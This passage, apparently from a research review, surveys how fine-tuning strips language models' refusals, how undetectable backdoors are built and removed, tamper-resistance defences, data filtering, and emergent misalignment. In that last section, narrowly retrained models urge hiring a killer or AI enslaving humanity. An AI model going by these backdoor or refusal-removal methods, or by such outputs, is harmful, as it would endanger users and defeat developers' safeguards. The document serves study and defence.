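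This is a good remedy, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since extra refusal examples should help whatever the cause is. A method aimed directly at overwriting penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. It did worse, and the rate was still 45%.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after further training but didn't have to relearn refusal from scratch, which suggests that its safety training had not been erased. Ten examples that gave Llama-2-7B a new identity raised its rate of harmful replies to 99.8%. Ten safety examples then restored its refusals, at least on the five requests shown. Freezing the bottom six layers during the identity training kept the rate of harmful replies at about 1%.

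Other work examines models' internal workings. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless fine-tuning leaves the internal representation of safety intact but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that models' internal recognition of harm grows clearer as a harmful reply goes on, even though the model keeps writing. Harmful training data may do deeper damage. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on ten harmful examples shifted the internal directions associated with refusal, and generic forgetting doesn't adequately explain the shift.

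Surprisingly, training on maths problems affects the safety weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that the first training steps on an unrelated task barely change those weights, but that the curvature of the loss gradually bends later steps towards changing them.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

These accounts can all be partly true, but they make some different predictions.

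If the first words of a reply matter most, limiting changes to them should make harmful behaviour harder to teach. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens. The model then gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it could still learn harmless tasks nearly as well. They also tried deeper safety training, using replies that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. The resulting model resisted being forced into a harmful opening, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

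Someone could distinguish elasticity from forgetting by training small models on a large dataset and a small one, in both orders, and then on unrelated data. The theorem predicts that the models will retain what they learned from the larger dataset in either order. If they instead retained whatever they learned first, the popular summary would be right. Losing what they learned first would look like ordinary forgetting.

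Huang and colleagues gave models safety training, weakened it with other fine-tuning, and then repeated the safety training. The models relearned much faster than they had learned the first time. If the other fine-tuning had erased the safety training, or had only pulled the models back towards their pre-trained state, they would have returned to their starting point and should have taken as long to relearn. Together with the work on internal representations, the result suggests that later training often disconnects a safety lesson without destroying it. Most of this evidence comes from models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

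### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Whoever trains a model can tamper with the training procedure as well as supply the examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

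They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possibility. They prove two main results, which differ in how much the tester can see.

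The broader result covers any classifier, but assumes the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. It also assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and if so changes the answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such signatures, so a tester has almost no chance of finding one. An engineer who reads the network might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't construct an input that triggers it.

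The other result allows the tester to read every weight and all the training data, but it covers only some networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random. One version computes

answer = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks normal but is tied to a secret vector s, so that adding s to the input shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

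Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer kinds of encryption rely on the same problems. A version for another common type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph. In both cases the company can use the agreed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers, so a bank that audits the training has to check those numbers too.

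Further training may not help either. The same paper proves that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer and roughly the same size, so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever loss function is used. A signature backdoor in such a network survives any amount of fine-tuning, although a customer who noticed that fine-tuning had no effect would have reason to be suspicious.

The weight-reading result doesn't extend to today's language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than its holder. Their own construction gives the key holder a provable advantage and covers deep networks, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much,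 and the inputs must be whole numbers. Under these conditions, no test can reliably separate honest models from tampered ones, even with unlimited computing power. Here the key instead lets its holder make two distant inputs look almost identical to the model. Another team has extended undetectable backdoors to language models by scrambling programs so that nobody can read them, but Bogdanov and colleagues judge that method far from practical.

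An outsider who can only poison the training data doesn't get this protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows why, using an argument that depends on the training algorithm working the same way for everyone. If training can learn a trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In tests with secret-key triggers on language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction either both succeeded or both stayed at chance. The defender still needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and these can be very hard to find if the trigger is rare.

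### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs to remove backdoors without having to find them. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong, and a user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 20, has the program compute 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, and then has it add the two answers, 57 and 25. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. A fault planted at 37 + 45 hardly matters, because the user almost never enters that sum directly.

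For a model, the defender queries it at random points related to the input of interest and works out the answer from the outputs. If the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, two random points on a line through the input are enough for an estimate, and taking the median of many estimates removes the effect of planted errors. An attacker can still shift the result within a margin of error, which in the basic version grows in proportion to the number of input variables. Other versions handle polynomials and simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees.

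An older defence adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting every point near the chosen input, whereas the newer method queries points spread over the whole range of inputs.

The only thing the defender has to assume about the model is good average accuracy, which a few random samples can confirm. The defender must also assume something about the world, that the true answers have a regular structure of a known kind. Goldwasser and colleagues give no general condition for which structures are enough. A loan decision might come close to a shallow decision tree, but a chatbot's replies to arbitrary requests fit none of the structures they cover.

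## Experiments that retrain a model to do harm

Anyone who can train a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, using the same procedure its developer used to teach it to refuse. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much training this takes, what the retrained models can do, and how much harder developers can make such retraining.

In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples. This cost under 20 cents on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, according to *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Also in October 2023, Xianjun Yang and colleagues did much the same to open-weight models with about 100 examples, in *Shadow Alignment*. Developers have since replaced those models, and the newer ones might be harder to retrain this way.

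### Tampering with 21 open models

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Six methods fine-tuned it on some form of harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one disturbed its internal representations as it ran, without changing its weights. For each model and method, the team ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

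An automatic judge called StrongREJECT scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam. Without that condition, the search turned up models that looked very harmful but had lost most of their ability. For example, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18% in one case.

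All 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from a more sophisticated method.

In a smaller follow-up test, the larger model was no more resistant to harmful retraining. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 have nearly three trillion weights, so some of these numbers may not apply to them.

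### Losing refusals by accident

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, but much less than harmful fine-tuning did. On Llama-3-8B, the average harm score was 0.35 after the two harmless methods and 0.85 after the harmful ones. The 0.35 overstates the harm an ordinary customer would see, because it comes from the worst of 40 trials.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models. Their attack success rate is the share of 330 harmful requests for which an automatic judge rated the model's answer as harmful.

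| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Maths problems | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Database queries plus 100 harmful examples | 96.7% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The harmless rows vary widely, even between studies. Llama 3 reached only 7.6% after training on maths problems, whereas Alssum and colleagues measured 66% for the older Llama-2-7B after maths training. The last row is more consistent. Useful data did not dilute the effect of the harmful examples, which fits the earlier finding that training on an unrelated subject doesn't preserve refusals.

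Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer an explanation of why some harmless data do more damage than others. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses an innocent question because it sounds alarming. If a customer's dataset pairs such questions with helpful answers, each example moves the model from refusing to complying, just as harmful examples do. In the one-weight model, a "comply" label lowers the chance of refusal whether or not the request should have been refused.

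If a pest-control firm fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' questions about poison, the model may become less inclined to refuse requests of any kind, even though nothing in the data is harmful. This could happen because the model refuses many of the questions at first, and the training corrects it each time.

To test the idea, the researchers reworded ordinary questions so that a model would be more likely to refuse them, but kept the harmless answers. A judge scored the retrained models' replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.13 after training on ordinary data, 2.82 after training on the reworded data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

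A more tightly controlled experiment used four versions of the same 100 questions, with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four versions. After training, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Each version had only one training run, so the exact figures may not mean much, but their order is what the explanation predicts.

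However, a dataset that provoked many refusals wasn't enough by itself to make the model answer harmful requests in general. When the alarming questions formed a recognisable special case, the model learned to answer them but still refused most harmful requests.

On 200 ordinary questions, the retrained Llama refused 3.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% before retraining, so a firm that tested the model only on its own work could easily miss the damage.

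*Safety Offset Learning* is only partly a study of accidents, though, because the team built its data to provoke refusals. Ordinary data barely changed the same models. An accident of this kind needs a dataset that happens to provoke refusals, and the experiments don't show how many customers have one. A customer who lost the refusals by accident, such as the pest-control firm, would probably welcome a repair, unlike someone who removed them on purpose.

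### Willingness and ability

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with harmful requests but doesn't improve its ability to carry them out. The warehouse robot can already drive fast, and a few examples might undo the safety training that taught it to slow down near people. Its weights contain nothing about locks, so teaching it to pick them would require many demonstrations, and perhaps a better hand.

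TamperBench scores reflect both whether a model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are. After tampering, the chat versions of the Llama models scored somewhat higher than the versions without chat training. Hossain and colleagues found that both refused about equally often, but the chat versions gave better answers. How much a person gains by removing a model's refusals therefore depends on what the model could already do.

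Fine-tuning can also add ability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning could make open-weight models better at dangerous chemistry. It is harder to measure how much ability someone with ample funding could add this way. The most thorough public attempt came from a developer that was about to release a model.

### OpenAI's attempt on its own model

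Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

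The researchers first used a round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell close to 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

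The researchers compared the retrained model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for instance, give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology the retrained model improved considerably. On a test of long written answers, it scored above the human experts' baseline, whereas the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the retrained model's improvement came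 from no longer refusing and having a browser.

The retrained model hardly improved at hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training it to comply couldn't help, and browsing helped on only about 4% of them. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Neither the retrained model nor o3 could get through any of the simulated networks without hints. The failures were mostly due to general weaknesses: the model lost track of time limits, misused its tools and gave up on good approaches too early. More training on hacking didn't fix these weaknesses, since the model had already had a lot of training in such work. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set.

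OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

This is good evidence that it is much easier to make a model willing to do harm than to make it more capable of harm, and it comes from a team with unusually good training tools. But OpenAI was judging its own product. The team didn't retrain the rival models, so it understated what an attacker could get from them. It also didn't train gpt-oss on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, which might have increased its capability more than reinforcement learning did.

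The conclusion is also specific to the models of 2025. Retraining couldn't make gpt-oss a capable hacker because the model was weak at long practical tasks of any kind, and newer models are much better at them. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a serious risk even if no single release looked like a big step.

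The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) called tests of this kind a necessary step before releasing weights. It argues that a developer who publishes weights is releasing every variant that others will make from them, and that ordinary tests of the original model give only a lower bound on what the worst variant could do.

Testers don't always need to train refusals out of a model. In 2026, British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped to develop software exploits without refusing, so only its ability limits how much it can help a user with such work.

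### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could try to release a model that lacks the knowledge needed to do the harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strict version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of them and restored those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

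The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. These models did as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data, but they scored no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they couldn't compare the possible answers. This format matters because picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test is right 46% of the time.

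The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

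In 2025 this filtering was the strongest measured defence against deliberate retraining, but there are several ways round it. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but all the defences failed when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably point out that a person who can already find the right documents gains less from the model.

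A bigger worry is that the longest retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, which is tiny compared with the attacker's budget in Wallace and colleagues' scenario. The result shows that relearning takes more computing than removing refusals, but not that a well-funded attacker would fail.

Removing only part of the biology data from a model's training may do little to limit its abilities. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues expected the model to perform worse than o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut, but it did not. They found this somewhat reassuring because it may mean that restoring the texts would bring no quick gain, but it also means the reduction had achieved little.

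Some researchers are trying to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) started with filtered data and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that raised the model's loss on text from the unwanted field instead of lowering it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical training text as a model trained on filtered data alone. Stronger suppression reduced general performance somewhat, though the trade-off improved with size across the models they tested.

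Teaching the model false facts worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong biology into the training data, expecting it to strengthen the filter, but it often raised the model's scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the model picked up enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also removes knowledge that honest users want, such as biology that is used in vaccine research. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such dual-use information is hard to filter well, but argues that filtering is still safer than anything added after training. It suggests that a company with a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. A company that publishes its model's weights can't restrict access this way.

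Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that, when they did so, no one had tested how well this safeguard survives retraining in models of that type.

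### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to hacking, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, before its open release. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that the cuts covered both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and that Moonshot hoped to keep the model's general programming skill.

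Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting flaws in real software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still far better at hacking than the model it replaced. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limit of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model was already ahead.

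There are two reasons to expect less from this than from *Deep Ignorance*. First, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It therefore still had whatever K3's base had learned about software flaws. Second, hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has most of what it needs to exploit one, and the developer can't filter out programming without ruining the product.

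The 81% is also the score of the model as Moonshot released it. For an open-weight model, it would be more useful to know how far retraining could raise that score, and at what cost. The version without the cuts suggests that retraining could regain at least nine or ten points.

### Training for tamper resistance

Other defences leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its weights resist retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen of these and groups them by what they try to deny the attacker. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. For instance, the developer might simulate an attack during safety training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack makes little progress. Others let the attack proceed but make it wreck the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a model that is willing to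 do harm but too impaired to be useful.

All fifteen have the same weakness. The developer prepares for an attack of limited size or kind, but once the weights are public, an attacker can keep training past the point the developer prepared for.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after training than before. On Llama-3.1 at the fastest speed, the six defended models finished with StrongREJECT scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

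One defence, a method called VAA, held on the model Zephyr, which never scored above 0.069. But even before any attack, the defence had lowered Zephyr's average on four general tests to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. In some other runs, the attackers restored the harmful behaviour but the model lost some general ability, which is a partial success for the defender. Each run used a single random seed, and an even longer attack might have overcome Zephyr's defence too.

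Hossain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. Among the hardened models that others had published, the one made with a method called TAR did best. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the model's exam score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. They also cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last several hundred.

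These defences work better against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a specially tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by mistake. The same defence made almost no difference against full-strength fine-tuning.

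### Hosted services and downloaded weights

A company that hosts fine-tuning keeps the model's weights, so it can inspect customers' training examples, test the retrained model, repair it, or refuse the job. Screening the submitted data has been shown to be imperfect, as Hossain and colleagues note, so the later checks also matter.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose screening examples by what they would do to the model instead of by what they contain. Let L be the loss on a customer's example and S a score for how safely the model responds to harmful requests. In the simplest case, one training step moves the weights by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each weight. The safety score then changes by about

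−η (∇L · ∇S)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the results. If the product is large and positive, the example pushes the model away from safe behaviour, however innocent it looks. This makes the method a natural candidate for data like the pest-control firm's.

The service would first fine-tune on the full dataset and test the result. If the model failed, the service would drop the examples with the highest products and train again, and it would reject the job if no version was both safe and useful. With harmful examples mixed into ordinary datasets, the method kept the attack success rate below 6%. The method depends on the company having a reliable safety test, and a model that misbehaves only in situations the test doesn't cover would pass.

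A model retrained to do harm can be repaired quickly. Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone harmful fine-tuning and trained them a little more on a single example, a harmful request paired with a refusal, chosen from 256 candidates. The attack success rate fell from 95.5% to 0% for Llama 3, from 98.8% to 10% for Qwen2.5, and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral, which was below Mistral's rate before the harmful fine-tuning. The models kept the useful skills they had learned from harmless data. On Llama-2, the repair took a minute or two of computing.

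The repair also worked on a closed model. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on database queries through OpenAI's service raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 12.4%, and ten refusal examples, the fewest the service accepts, brought it back to 0%. That so few examples were enough fits the evidence that retraining often disables safety training without erasing it. But such a small repair is probably no harder to undo than the original safeguards were, so the company would have to repeat it after every round of fine-tuning.

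Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can skip the screening and has no reason to run the repair, and the developer can't recall the copies. Many open-weight models are already public in versions with the refusals removed, so a user may not need to do the training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will probably lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and the greater concern is the few who are highly motivated. The report adds that these people may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones, with less chance of the company noticing than if they tested the closed models directly.

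## Experiments in which one bad lesson spreads

If an engineer shortens the fixed-program robot's stopping distance, the robot becomes more dangerous in the aisles, but its rule for recharging doesn't change. A trained robot's habits share the same weights, so a lesson about one habit can change the others. Since 2025, researchers have taught language models one narrow bad habit and then found harmful behaviour in subjects the training never covered, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

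### Flawed code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, without comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The requests never mentioned security.

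The retrained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as expected. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but the retrained one gave them 20% of the time. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer, and it recommended that AI enslave humanity. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models showed the effect much less.

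These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%. The 20% rate therefore shows that the effect exists, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

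### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model, and none became misaligned in the same way.

One kind of comparison model learned from secure answers to similar programming requests. It behaved well, so fine-tuning on thousands of pieces of code is not enough by itself to cause the problem.

Another kind of model learned from the same flawed code, but this time the user had openly asked for flaws, for example to teach a security class. Since the code was the same, the flaws alone can't explain the effect either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up on the intent behind an answer, since slipping a flaw into a trusting user's program implies malice in a way that supplying one on request doesn't.

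The last kind of model learned only to stop refusing harmful requests, and it rarely volunteered harm in reply to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer harm in reply to innocent questions, but it still refused most harmful requests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o, it refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% before training. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different fault from the loss of refusals, and a test for one can miss the other.

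Two further experiments extended the finding. In one, a GPT-4o instructed to be evil continued about 15,000 number sequences, often with numbers such as 666 and 911. The team deleted the instructions and trained a fresh GPT-4o on the numbers alone. It too gave misaligned answers, most often when the question demanded a format like that of the training data. In the other, the team trained a base model, which had been pre-trained but had no chat or safety training. It also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't require safety training. But this model answered everything in code, and it was sometimes hard to tell whether an answer showed bad values or just bad code.

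The control for intent is the most interesting of these and also the least secure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. Versions trained on unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on openly requested flaws. If anything, this reverses the original result. A more sensitive measure did favour the original result, because the first training step on unrequested flaws raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on requested ones.

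### A villain the model already knew

Language models learn from novels, forum arguments and film scripts, so they can imitate villains as well as helpful assistants. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training on bad examples strengthens a villainous character, or persona, that the model learned in pre-training. The character then appears outside coding tasks too, because nothing in the examples limits it to code.

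Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features (2.1 million in this case), each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They ran the model on a set of open questions before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused misaligned answers, and narrowed the list to ten. Strengthening one of the ten, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

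The same team found that bad advice could spread as flawed code had. They wrote sets of bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and training GPT-4o on any one of them made it broadly misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice.

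Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training used no examples of bad answers, only a score that went up when the model's own answers were wrong. Such a score carries far less information than 6,000 written examples. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had a representation of general misbehaviour and that little training was needed to bring it out. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

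OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, found that several of the features that bad advice had weakened were connected with giving clear, practical help. Restoring the strongest of these brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the retrained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

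Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training. He had a model without the harmful training read the same replies twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. He used the differences in the model's internal activity to find a small set of directions that represented the kind of speaker. When he blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful training raised its misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

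This is strong evidence that the persona directions matter, at least in one model. But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad habit, so the block may have stopped it from learning anything bad. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether anyone can separate the narrow lesson from the broad one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. A model that had switched should behave badly on every subject. They trained six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 real user questions. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training questions. The greater this distance, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead instructed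 models to act evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind.

They also found that the internal direction behind one model's misalignment may be useless for reducing another's. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also reduced misalignment by about half, even though the content stayed the same.

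Li and colleagues make a good case against a complete change of character. Their results are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training strengthens villainous features that are most active on questions resembling the training data. The number-sequence experiment also fits that version.

### Why the narrow lesson may be harder to learn

Harm can spread through a persona, but the training examples never require it to spread. A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay honest about everything else. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to be harmful in only one area.

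A model with two weights shows one way this could happen. Let b be a general tendency to give harmful answers and m an extra tendency that applies only to medical questions. The total tendency towards harm is

kb + m for medical questions, and kb for all others

where k is how strongly the general tendency affects any one answer. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. A training step on bad medical advice therefore moves b by kg and m by g, where g depends on the step size and the model's error. The tendency towards harm rises by (k² + 1)g on medical questions and by k²g on all others, so the share of the lesson that spreads is

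k² / (k² + 1)

If k is 0.1, about 1% of the lesson spreads, and if k is 3, 90% does. In the second case, gradient descent mostly changes the broad weight, b, because this reduces the error faster, although nothing in the data requires it. A trainer could stop the spread by adding good answers on other subjects, which would push b back down and leave the medical lesson stored in m.

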